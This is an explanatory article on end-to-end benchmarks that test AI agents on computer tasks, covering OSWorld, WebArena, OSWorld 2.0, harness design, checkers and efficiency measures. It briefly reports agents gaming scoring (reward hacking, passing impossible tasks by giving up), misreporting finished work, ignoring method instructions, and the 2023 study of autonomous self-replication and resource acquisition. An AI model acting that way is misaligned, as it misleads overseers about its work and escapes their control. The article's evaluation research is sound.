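# Testing whether AI models can complete tasks on their own, from text-only work to desktop control

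## What an end-to-end autonomy test is

An end-to-end autonomy test gives an AI agent a goal and a computer, lets it act without help, and checks whether it finished the job. The job can be as small as adding page numbers to a document or as large as an afternoon of office work across several programs. Companies that build agents run these tests to find out what their products can do for customers. Safety researchers run them too, because a system that can finish a long job on its own can also do harm without help.

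### The parts of a test

By itself, a language model only produces text. It becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop, in which it receives an observation, chooses an action, sees what changed, and continues until it stops or something stops it. This software, called the *harness* or scaffold, supplies the instructions, tools and memory, and carries out the actions the model chooses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. The same model may therefore score differently in a better harness.

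The *environment* is the computer system the agent works in, including its files, programs and websites. Testers have to be able to reset it, so they often use a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and restore a saved copy before each attempt. In an *end-to-end task*, the agent receives an instruction, handles every step itself, and is scored on the finished result.

A good small example comes from OSWorld, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for agents that operate a desktop. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, assembled 369 tasks, and a later review by the research group Epoch AI quotes one of them: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A run goes like this:

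1. The environment starts a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint.
2. The harness sends the model the instruction and a picture of the screen.
3. The model replies with a line or two of code that moves the mouse or presses keys. It might click the second-to-last slide in the side panel, then hold Shift and click the last one. The virtual machine runs the code, and the harness sends back a new picture.
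4. This repeats until the model issues a special action called DONE or runs out of steps. Another action, FAIL, is for tasks that the model judges impossible, and about 8% of the tasks are impossible on purpose.
5. The environment saves the file if it has to and copies it out. A *checker*, a program that inspects the final state, then compares the file with a correct version or looks at the properties that matter.

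The agent's closing message doesn't affect whether it passes. If it duplicated one slide but reported duplicating two, it fails. Anthropic makes the same point with an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's method doesn't matter either, so one that duplicated the slides with a script instead of using the slide panel would pass.

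Xie and colleagues formalise the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s_t*, which includes files and settings that no screenshot shows. The agent receives an observation *o_t* and chooses an action *a_t*, and the computer moves to a new state *s_{t+1}* that depends on *s_t* and *a_t*. A reward function returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be above 0 only at the final step. The agent never sees the whole state, and its actions affect what it sees next. Cheaper tests remove one or both of these features.

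### What quizzes and click tests leave out

In a question-and-answer benchmark, the model gets one prompt and gives one response, which a grader compares with a key. Such tests cost little to run and can cover a great deal of knowledge. But a model can explain correctly how to duplicate two slides and still be unable to do it, and the benchmark doesn't penalise it for overlooking a dialog box, working on the wrong file or stopping one step early. The benchmark also has no state to change, so a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. In a working environment, a wrong click at step 3 can alter everything the agent sees from step 4 onward.

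Tests of a single component skill come closer to an end-to-end autonomy test. One such skill is *grounding*, matching an intended action to the right place on the screen. In the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark, a model gets a screenshot and an instruction, and its click is correct if it lands inside the single box that annotators drew around the target. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading grounding models score 93 to 96% on this benchmark.

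A high score on a test of single clicks doesn't show that a model can complete a whole task. Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability 0.95, the steps are independent, and a single miss ruins the job. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.95^*n*. That is 74% for six steps, the median for OSWorld by a count that Epoch AI cites, and 21% for thirty steps, roughly what agents take on the same benchmark. These assumptions are too harsh, since an agent that misses a button can often notice and click again. The outcome therefore depends a lot on noticing and repairing errors, which a test of single clicks gives the model no chance to do.

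Component tests also tend to accept only one right answer when the screen offers several. Yuan and colleagues took clicks that the box rule had rejected, executed them in two live web applications, and compared the results with those of clicking the intended target. About one in five of the rejected clicks on a code-hosting site carried out the instruction, as did about one in three in an online shop, where a product's picture and title, for example, open the same page. The effect on ScreenSpot-v2 is small, an estimated undercount of 0.2 to 1.8 points.

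The same problem affects tests that grade each step of a longer task against a recorded demonstration. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that during reinforcement learning, these scores only weakly predicted whether agents finished tasks, because a valid action loses points if it differs from the recorded one. A more conservative training method made the scores better predictors.

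*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) provides more direct evidence that finishing a job takes more than its component skills. It has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of tasks on a revised version of the original and 20.6% on the new one. In the failures the paper examined, agents mostly handled the clicking and coding well, but they dropped constraints stated in the instructions, missed messages that arrived midway, and skipped the final check. Scores have since risen, with Claude Opus 5 completing 44.33% on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

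End-to-end tests also have limitations. Testers can't tell from a "fail" alone whether the agent misread the screen, misunderstood the request or clicked the wrong menu. Component tests are much better at identifying the cause. A pass doesn't show how the agent completed the task, either. Xie and colleagues concede that they found no efficient way to detect side effects, so an agent that duplicated the slides but also deleted a neighbouring file might well pass. The result also depends on how the checker's author defined success. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer.

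### Ability, permission and inclination

People use the word *autonomy* for at least three different properties: whether an agent *can* finish a job unaided, whether people *allow* it to act unaided, and whether it *tends* to do so when it has the choice. End-to-end autonomy tests measure the first. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that the field has no standard way of classifying or measuring degrees of autonomy.

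In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use "autonomy" to mean something close to permission: the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A weak agent that runs simple calculations in the background all day with nobody watching sits high on this scale, well above a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise rates capability and permission on separate scales, so that an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much freedom an organisation grants it.

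In practice, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics. Feng and colleagues want separate tests that include a user in the task and record how much involvement the agent requests. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a benchmark score as sufficient reason to leave an agent unsupervised. It is a weak objection to the benchmarks themselves, as long as people understand that they measure ability.

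An agent might have the ability and access rights to copy its own files to another server, but no inclination to do it unless someone told it to. An end-to-end test gives the agent its goal, so a pass shows that the agent can pursue that goal, but not whether it would choose to on its own.

Ability and inclination are not perfectly separated, though. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks leave out a fact that only the user knows, and a simulated user will supply it if the agent asks. Agents often guess instead. This looks like a failure of inclination, since they could have asked, but it lowers a score that is supposed to measure ability. "Without help" therefore means that nobody steers or rescues the agent, though the agent may still need to ask the user a sensible question.

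### From a text answer to a whole desktop

Evaluators run tests in settings that differ in how much of a computer the agent can see and operate.

| Setting | What the agent receives | What it can do | A finished job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text answer | A written question | Write a reply | A correct answer |
| Command line | The text output of commands | Type commands, write and run programs | Software that passes its tests |
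| Browser | Web pages, as page code or pictures | Click, type, move between pages | An order in the shop's database |
| Full desktop | The screen, sometimes with a text description of its elements | Use mouse and keyboard in any program | An edited presentation |

The rows are ordered by breadth of access, which has little to do with difficulty. Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, includes building the core of the Linux operating system from source code, which is much harder than duplicating two slides. The first row is a starting point, since a text answer involves no environment and is usually just a quiz.

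The broader settings contain the narrower ones, since a desktop has both a browser and a command line. Epoch AI judged that an agent could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks with the command line alone, and could replace much of the intended mouse work with commands and scripts in a further 30%, so a desktop score partly measures how well an agent uses the command line. Some newer benchmarks mix the settings deliberately. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists WeaveBench, with 114 tasks that combine windows, commands, code and web pages, and Agents' Last Exam, with more than a thousand expert-sourced tasks on Windows and Linux.

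To judge how useful an agent is, evaluators want to test it on everything from text-only work to desktop control, because people's jobs involve the whole range. Much office software, especially old company systems, may have no practical interface except the screen, so an agent that excels at the command line may be no use there. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o a screenshot plus a text description of the screen. It completed 10 of the 24 operating-system tasks (42%), which lean toward the command line, but only 6% of the office tasks. Human testers completed 75% and 72%. Twenty-four tasks is a small sample and GPT-4o is long out of date, but a score from only one of these settings would have badly misrepresented what that agent could do.

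An agent may be able to reach a dangerous goal by several routes, and success by any one of them matters for judging risk. An agent that struggles to do a task with a mouse may manage it by typing commands, so failure on a desktop test is weak evidence that it cannot do the task at all. Some developers' safety policies already attach consequences to findings of autonomous capability. Feng and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy treats even "low-level autonomous capabilities" as a sign of significantly higher risk.

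### The 2023 autonomous-tasks study

Concern about risk also led to one of the early studies of this kind. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) examined whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles in the outside world. They called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" and argued that question-and-answer benchmarks were a poor guide to them. The study was the first public report from ARC Evals, now called METR, which described it as a pilot for the evaluations that safe development would need.

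The researchers built four simple agents by connecting language models to tools, and gave them 12 tasks of increasing difficulty. Between them, the agents completed four of the easier tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The study tested only ability and did not examine whether a model would be inclined to replicate. Despite the failures, the researchers wrote that their tests could not rule out that agents in the near future would have these abilities.

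Those agents have since been superseded, and evaluators now face the opposite problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred software tasks and rates an agent by how long the tasks it can complete take humans, not by how long it can run unattended. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

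## How an agent sees and acts, from text to a desktop

Suppose an agent is asked to fill each blank cell in the region column of a sales spreadsheet with the value above it. Cell A2 holds "North", A3 and A4 are empty, A5 holds "South", and so on. An agent that can run code can do this in a few lines, while one with only a mouse and keyboard has to navigate a grid of small cells and several menus.

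### The four parts of a task

Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, define a computer task as *x* = (*E*, *s_0*, *p*, *V*):

- *E* is the environment, here a virtual machine with a spreadsheet program on it.
- *s_0* is the initial state. The file is open and the blanks are in place. Xie and colleagues often start a task midway, for example with a presentation already on page five, because people tend to want help in the middle of their work.
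- *p* is the instruction, in ordinary language.
- *V* is the verification function, or checker. It takes the record of the run, τ, and the final state, *s_T*, and returns a score *r* = *V*(τ, *s_T*).

OSWorld stores these details in a configuration file. For a task about updating someone's accounts, the file specifies the instruction, the workbook and receipts to download, a command to open the workbook, and the function that compares certain cells of the saved workbook with a correct copy.

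The definition lets *V* use the record of the run, but OSWorld's checkers mostly inspect the final state, which may not show whether an agent followed instructions about method. For example, Xie and colleagues observed an agent use a command-line tool to cut a video after it was told to use GIMP, an image editor.

The definition leaves out the agent, the harness and the step budget, all of which also affect the score.

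### From observation to checker

At the start of each turn, the harness builds a prompt from the instruction, the current observation and some history. In the original OSWorld experiments, the history was the three most recent pairs of observation and action. Other harnesses send the full history, which preserves early details but makes the prompt longer with every step. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

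In OSWorld, the model's reply is usually a few lines of Python that call pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, so a click looks like `pyautogui.click(319, 268)`. Besides DONE and FAIL, the model can also reply WAIT when the screen is slow. Many newer models instead return a structured tool call with the name of an action and its settings, and the harness translates the call.

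This translation can go wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test application that records the keys and clicks it receives, then sent it 94 kinds of action through a common software route, and eleven failed. A request to type "<" produced ">", which would silently change a spreadsheet formula, and accented letters disappeared. Some harnesses also garbled correct replies. When a model asked to scroll down by five notches, one harness scrolled up by 600. Another released the Ctrl key before the click it was meant to modify. All 94 actions worked after repairs, but without such a check these errors look like the model's mistakes.

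The turns repeat until the model issues DONE or FAIL, or reaches a limit on steps or time. The checker then computes the score. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps and 30 minutes, while Aggarwal and colleagues allowed 500 steps in some runs.

### One spreadsheet, several interfaces

With a *text answer*, the model can explain how to fill the blanks, but it doesn't change the file. It can also print the finished column if the prompt includes the table. If it skips a row or mentions a menu that the user's version of the program doesn't have, the mistake goes unnoticed until somebody tries to follow the answer.

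On the *command line*, the agent receives the text its commands print, and it can run any program the system allows. Microsoft's *Fill a Value Down into Blank Cells in a Column* contains an Excel script for this job that is equally short for five rows or 50,000. It selects the blank cells in column A, gives each a formula that refers to the cell above, and then replaces the formulas with their values. Without the last step, sorting the table later could attach regions to the wrong rows.

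Scripts often fail without any visible sign. This one converts every formula in column A to a fixed value, including any intentional ones. It also continues after an error, so a failed run can look like a successful one. An agent that sees only command output can't see what is open on the screen. If it edits the file on disk while the spreadsheet program has an older copy open, the program may later save that copy over the agent's work.

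In a *browser*, the agent can receive the page's code, or a text outline of its elements, and then click, type or move between pages. The code is often long and hard to read, and it may omit content the agent needs. Some web spreadsheets, for example, draw their grid as a picture, so the text contains no cells to fill. Pop-ups are also a common obstacle. Xie and colleagues describe agents that kept trying to use a page while a cookie notice was blocking it.

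Live websites also make testing harder because they change and sometimes block automated visitors. Xie and colleagues' OSWorld project page lets testers drop eight Google Drive tasks that may fail to start, which leaves 361. Aggarwal and colleagues kept only the 295 OSWorld tasks that three reviewers agreed did not depend on a live public service.

WebArena, an early benchmark for browser agents, hosts its own working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 812 tasks for these sites from 241 templates. An agent sees a page as code, as an accessibility tree or as a screenshot. It acts by naming a numbered element to click or type into, or by opening a tab or web address. The best of the first agents, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%.

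When Xie and colleagues gave computer science students 100 WebArena tasks, the students completed 88% of them, with a median time of 35 seconds. A human baseline evidently depends on which people take the test and which tasks they get. Tasks from OSWorld, Xie and colleagues' own benchmark, took a median of 112 seconds. Xie and colleagues also criticise WebArena for not letting an agent right-click or hold Ctrl while clicking, so it can't select several separate items in a list as a person would.

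An *accessibility tree* extends the text approach to a whole desktop. The full tree is usually over a million tokens long (tokens are the small units of text that models process), so Xie and colleagues keep only the type, name, text, position and size of each visible, usable element. About 90% of the observations they sampled then fit in roughly 6,300 tokens. In the spreadsheet, cell A3 might appear as a line with its name, position and size but no text. The agent can read that the cell is empty, add half the cell's width and height to its position to find the centre, click there and type "North".

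The agent has to scroll to find cells outside the window, and some programs describe their elements badly or not at all. Trees are also slow to generate. Abhyankar and colleagues measured 3 to 26 seconds per tree, with office programs among the slowest. When they added the tree to a screenshot, their agent went from 14 steps to the limit of 50 on a spreadsheet task, but from 49 steps to 17 on an image-editing task. They sampled only one task per program, so this is weak evidence about any particular program, but it suggests that more information can make an agent perform worse.

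With *screenshots and pixel coordinates*, the agent gets a picture of the screen and has to say where to click. A reply in the LibreOffice forum thread *Does Calc has such special option as there is in Excel* suggests a formula plus a special paste that skips empty cells. To fill the empty cells in column A this way, the agent can start a spare column with a formula that repeats the cell above, then double-click the square at the cell's corner to copy the formula down. It then pastes column A over the spare column, skipping the empty cells, so the region names replace some of the formulas and the remaining formulas repeat those names. Finally, it copies the results back to column A as plain values. The square is only a few pixels wide, and a double-click that misses it may open the cell for editing.

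Xie and colleagues print the code from a run on a similar job, in which an agent had to fill in the host cities of three conferences from 2013 to 2019. According to the comments in the code, the agent clicked at heights of 222, 268 and 289 pixels for cells C2, C3 and C4, and at 541 for C16. The last three heights fit rows 21 pixels apart, which would put C2 at 247 and the header, C1, at 226. The agent therefore probably clicked the header first and typed "Scottsdale" over it. Even with accurate clicks, the run would have failed, because the sheet had 21 cells to fill and the agent filled one per turn with a budget of 15 turns.

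A *mixed interface* combines the screen with code or tool calls. The agent can look at the spreadsheet to see which column has gaps, run a script to fill them, and look again to check. An agent without these calls can still use the mouse to open a terminal window and then type commands. One of the agents that Xie and colleagues tested extracted the subtitles from a video this way.

An agent with more tools can also make more wrong choices, and it has to know which computer each command runs on. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own command line on a separate machine from the task's files, so a script it ran there could not access the spreadsheet directly. They compared Codex with a simpler harness for the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. At low reasoning effort, Codex scored 75.6% against the simpler harness's 61.8% but took nearly twice as long. At medium effort,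 Codex scored 67.6% against the simpler harness's 75.6% and was also slower.

### The original OSWorld study

Xie and colleagues (2024) gave models the same 369 desktop tasks with four kinds of observation: the accessibility tree, a screenshot, both together, and *Set-of-Mark*. Set-of-Mark draws numbered boxes around the elements on the screen, so the model can reply "click 12" instead of giving coordinates. The study is a useful comparison of interfaces, even though its models are long out of date.

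| Observation | Best result | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini Pro 1.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility tree | 12.24% (GPT-4) | – | 11.36% | 4.81% | – |
| Screenshot | 5.80% (Gemini Pro Vision) | 5.26% | 5.03% | 5.40% | 2.42% |
| Screenshot and tree | 12.17% (GPT-4V) | 12.17% | 11.21% | 5.10% | 4.41% |
| Set-of-Mark | 11.77% (GPT-4V) | 11.77% | 4.59% | 7.79% | 6.72% |

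Computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.36% of them. Their success rate stayed between 70% and 75% in all five groups of tasks, while the agents' rates varied widely. No agent exceeded 8% on tasks that span several programs. Many agents scored zero on the spreadsheet tasks, where the best agent completed 8.5% and the students completed 62%.

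The scores in the table, though low, still overstate what some of the agents can do. An agent gets full marks on the 30 impossible tasks by replying FAIL. A program that replied FAIL to every task would have scored 8.1%, more than any agent that worked from screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up too readily and so passed tasks they didn't deserve to pass.

No kind of observation was best for every model. Adding the tree to the screenshot more than doubled GPT-4V's score and slightly lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's. Numbered boxes helped Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o did much worse with them than with the tree and screenshot. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes clutter screens such as spreadsheets, where every cell can have one. Some actions also need a precise point that no box marks.

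They nevertheless argued that screenshots alone should work best in the long run, because they are available even when a program provides no usable tree. Later results support this view. The agents that Aggarwal and colleagues tested work from screenshots, and the best now exceed the human score.

Poor grounding was the main obstacle in 2024. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of them, often after the agent had written a sensible plan. In one run, an agent had to reduce a photo's brightness in GIMP. It found the Colours menu, guessed that its entries were 28 pixels apart, and used that spacing to calculate where "Brightness-Contrast" should be. It opened and cancelled the dialogs for shadows, exposure, colour balance and colour temperature, but never found the right entry.

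A tree gives the agent exact positions for the elements it lists, and Set-of-Mark replaces positions with numbers. Neither helps when an element is missing from the list. The agents also failed more often after changes that would hardly bother a person. On 28 tasks where the best Set-of-Mark agent succeeded about 51% of the time, moving the window, shrinking it or covering the screen with other programs cut the success rate to between 15% and 37%.

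### Slow screens and several actions at once

A program may need a moment to open a menu or load a page. If the harness takes its next screenshot too early, the agent sees the old screen and may conclude that its click failed. OSWorld's software avoids most of these cases by pausing for two seconds after every action. The agent can also choose to wait.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested removing the pause. Their fast version returns a screenshot 2 to 28 milliseconds after the agent issues an action, compared with two to three seconds in typical systems. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the time spent on the environment's side fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. But the average task took 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, because the agent needed more turns. In one run it opened a Save As window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and 5.8 seconds later requested another.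 A pause of a tenth of a second would have been long enough for the window to appear. The success score barely changed.

Agents can save time by sending several actions in one turn. To fill a cell, an agent can click it, type "North" and press Enter without looking at the screen in between. Abhyankar and colleagues group actions whenever a person could carry them all out correctly from the same screenshot. This reduces the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9. Email tasks drop only from 9.6 to 8.8, since an agent needs to look again more often when a program keeps opening new windows.

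The drawback is that the agent can't react in the middle of a batch. If a warning box appears after the first click, the remaining keystrokes may go into the box. Strong models seem to manage this well. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra, at its highest tested effort, to one action per turn, its score stayed at 91.6% and the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds.

### Measuring steps and seconds

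Two agents can have the same success rate even if one finishes in one minute and the other needs forty. Abhyankar and colleagues first examined how an agent called Agent S2 spent its time on 37 OSWorld tasks. It took 12 minutes to double the line spacing of two paragraphs, which they estimate should take a person under 30 seconds. The agent spent 75% to 94% of its time planning and reviewing its own actions, and very little taking screenshots and moving the mouse.

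They then wrote an efficient human route for all 369 tasks and confirmed that each route passed the checker. Their efficiency score is zero for a failed task and *t_exp*/*t_actual* for a successful one, which is the number of steps in the human route divided by the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in 12 steps where the route has 6 scores 0.5. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

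Of the 16 agents evaluated, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had the best efficiency score. It completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 28.2% against human routes that count each action separately, and 17.4% against human routes with grouped actions. Leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The human routes mostly avoid scripts because the researchers wanted to represent a typical user. An agent that filled a spreadsheet with one command could therefore take fewer steps than "expected", so the measure suits agents that work the way people do.

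Step count is also an imperfect measure of time, since one turn can contain a single click or twenty actions. Aggarwal and colleagues instead time each run from when the agent receives the instruction until it stops, leaving out setup and checking. All agents use the same kind of virtual machine. To reduce the cost, the researchers selected 50 of the 295 usable OSWorld tasks that together rank agents in nearly the same order as the full set.

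The best agents now work at roughly human speed on these short tasks. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averaged 90 seconds and scored 90.8%, while the students' median time was 112 seconds. The comparison is rough because the students' figure covers all of the original tasks. Agents with equal scores can differ a lot in speed and price. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, matched the score of a higher-effort version of Astra but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and Astra at its highest effort both scored 91.6% in about 127 seconds, but Gemini cost $0.11 per task and Astra cost $0.71.

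More reasoning sometimes made an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% in an average of 492 seconds at low effort, and 57.6% in 268 seconds at medium effort. At medium effort, the agent wrote more than twice as much text but called the model far fewer times, because it made fewer useless attempts. At low effort, for instance, it repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text as key combinations instead of typing it. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, going from low to medium effort nearly doubled the time on OSWorld without improving the score. Finding the best setting requires trials on the kind of work in question.

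### When the screen changes in between

Waiting two seconds doesn't guarantee that the next screenshot shows the result of the last action. A notification may appear, another program may take over the keyboard, or a background job may finish. Some changes are almost invisible. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, note that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by one character in the title bar. An agent that misreads such a screen may count a failed step as progress and build on it.

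The benchmark tests this understanding with recorded screenshots from Linux desktops, so the model doesn't operate a computer. In 463 items, the model must put three shuffled screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model must also identify it. The model isn't told which items include such a screenshot. Random guessing would get 8.3% right. Another 1,550 items show the screen before and after a single action, and the model must identify the action and its details, such as where the click landed.

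The best of eight models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, correctly ordered the screenshots in 65.1% of the items without an intruder (a screenshot that doesn't belong) and fully solved 65.7% of the items with one. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intruder 97.1% of the time but got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. Removing the intruder leaves two screenshots, and guessing their order would have given about 49%, so the model was barely better than chance at ordering them.

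On single actions, the best models recognised clicks with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.96 out of 1. The best score for drags was about 0.75. For keyboard commands, no model named the exact key combination more than 46.4% of the time. Part of the difficulty lies in the screenshots. Human reviewers had already thrown out 43% of the candidate pairs because they could not tell from the two pictures which action had taken place.

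Pillai and colleagues report no human score, so it is hard to say how far these models fall short of a person. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, have reported OSWorld scores above 80%, so a model can do poorly on this test and still finish most short desktop tasks. The test also withholds the record of past actions that a working agent normally has. An agent can use that record to check that it pressed Save, but it still has to look at the screen to find out whether the file was saved.

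## Building a task that runs from instruction to finished work

A two-minute desktop task needs little more than an instruction, a starting file and a checker. A task that takes a person an hour or two also needs steps that depend on one another. Stringing small jobs together would be easier, but the score would mostly duplicate the results of testing those jobs separately. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, which led the work on *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), kept only tasks whose length came from dependent steps. It also required the information for each task to be realistic, which often meant scattering it across files, messages and old records.

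### Finding the work

Complete workflows are hard to find because they often involve private data and in-house software. Most public material consists of beginner tutorials and questions about single problems, so a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the 108 tasks. Annotators learned a field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software, then drafted tasks from Reddit discussions, tutorials and personal work experience. Each draft specified the instruction, input files and expected final state. A second annotator looked for drafts that were impossible, ambiguous or too similar to existing ones. The person who proposed a task also built its files and wrote its checker.

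Other sources contributed little. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but cost too much to scale up. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely supplied missing background afterwards. Language models proposed tasks quickly, but the files were unrealistic and the operations had little to do with each other. Their designs also overlooked alternative solutions, which left room for *reward hacking*, which means passing by exploiting the test.

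In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, explained how the team chose YouTube tutorials to build tasks around. The team dropped a tutorial if an agent could do the job without watching it, or if a script could replace the work on screen. It also avoided videos much longer than 30 minutes, which even strong agents struggle to process.

This approach depends on what a small, university-led team can learn about other people's jobs. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks. Mengqi Yuan said the benchmark leaves out the specialist software used in medicine, law and finance, although two tasks use a medical imaging program.

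In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) started from economic data instead. They multiplied the number of US workers in each occupation by its median salary, removed jobs that involve a lot of physical labour, and settled on a fictional software company, where an agent could do the work of developers, managers and finance staff. They still chose individual tasks using their experience, a government list of job tasks and brainstorming with language models. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on 175 tasks, an average of 17 hours per task.

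### Setting up the computer

Each OSWorld 2.0 task starts on a computer that already contains somebody's work, such as local files, open browser tabs, account records and old messages. The team also recreated the websites, including email, banking, team chat and application portals. The paper gives the number of sites as 31, but its appendix lists 48.

A recreated site keeps its data, such as the messages in an inbox, in a structured file. Setup code writes the starting version, and the agent is meant to change it only through the browser. The checker then reads the final version along with any uploaded files. Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail and VaultBank for an online bank, partly because an agent that closes a tab might go to the real Gmail if the copy had the same name. The sites let the team test work that crosses from one service to another, and about 65% of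 the tasks require at least two programs or sites.

The records in a task fit a single *user profile*, so names, dates, amounts and earlier submissions agree wherever they appear, except in tasks that include conflicts on purpose. Without this consistency, an agent that found two different totals could not tell an intended conflict from an annotator's mistake. The profile also lets the team leave a fact out of the instruction and put it in an old record. In 43 tasks, the agent has to work out something that neither the instruction nor any single obvious source provides.

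Some facts aren't on the computer, so the agent has to notice they are missing and ask the simulated user. A language model plays this user and answers from a limited set of facts about the task, because a simulated user who knew the whole solution could end up doing the task for the agent. The team tested the simulated user in 20 situations for each of 20 tasks, and human reviewers accepted every reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the team chose. Real users may be slower or vaguer than the simulated one, or give wrong answers.

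In ten tasks, emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it has to do, whereas a moving pop-up changes only where it should click. In one of these tasks, an accountant fills in a purchase order form according to rules that a manager posted in a chat channel. Later messages allow an exception for a camera, raise the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and name a different approved supplier, so entries that were right when the agent made them are now wrong. To complete the task, the agent has to keep checking the channel and go back over its earlier work.

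### An expense claim from start to finish

The main example in *OSWorld 2.0* combines all these parts. A user who attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The user tells the agent to find the receipts in the inbox, check them against the bank account, use other material on the desktop, and follow a guide that is already open. In the run the paper describes, an agent took 493 steps across five applications.

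The agent began with the guide, a tutorial for overseas travel claims. By step 9 it had reached the rules on attachments and the account codes, 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. It could not have guessed these codes, and it did not start filling in the form until almost 300 steps later.

The inbox held emails from the conference, an airline, Stanford and Airbnb. One Airbnb receipt was for three nights in San Diego and came to $1,230.62. The other, for four nights in Menlo Park, listed $1,846.00 for the nights, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total of $2,353.99. The agent had to pick the total from several plausible amounts. The team used real receipts because receipts written by a model tend to be simpler.

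The form also asked for an employee number and a cost centre, which were in neither the instruction nor the emails. At step 139 the agent opened an earlier claim in the reimbursement system and found both. The user had suggested looking at the previous claim for personal details, which made the employee number easier to find.

Next, at step 249, the agent filtered the transactions in the bank record by travel and found four charges, two for flights and two for accommodation, to compare with the receipts. It then wrote a short program that assembled three attachments from screenshots of the evidence.

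A new email can arrive during the work. According to Mengqi Yuan's talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, it changes a number, so the agent has to notice the email and find every place it has used the old figure. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can settle, and the agent is supposed to ask about it before submitting the claim.

The annotated steps of the run include neither the email nor a question to the user, but a visa task in the same benchmark shows an agent asking questions. The agent had completed nine questionnaires when it noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000, while the programme cost $18,000. It stopped before the final signature, explained the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. When the new file arrived, the agent asked again, because the file was in a hidden, randomly named folder and had the same account number and dates as the old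 one. The paper treats the second question as good judgement, though the odd folder may just be how the test delivers files.

The agent in the expense task submitted its claim at step 492, with five expense lines, an approver and three attachments. It earned 0.76 out of 1. The system accepted the claim, but the agent had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

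### Checking the task itself

With this many parts, a task can easily contain mistakes of its own. OSWorld 2.0 tasks go through three stages of quality control:

1. A coding agent writes unit tests, small programs that run the scoring rules on the expected solutions.
2. Two people independently complete the whole task. They check that the instruction and environment contain enough to solve it, and that the scoring covers the main work.
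3. Several strong AI agents attempt the task, and the team reads the records of their runs for gaps in the scoring and for solutions that nobody had anticipated.

A disagreement at any stage leads to a revision, and the team removes tasks that remain impossible or ambiguous. The team also looks for checkers that accept wrong results or reject correct ones. For example, a checker that inspects only the stops on a walking route would also accept a driving route, while an overly rigid checker would reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference.

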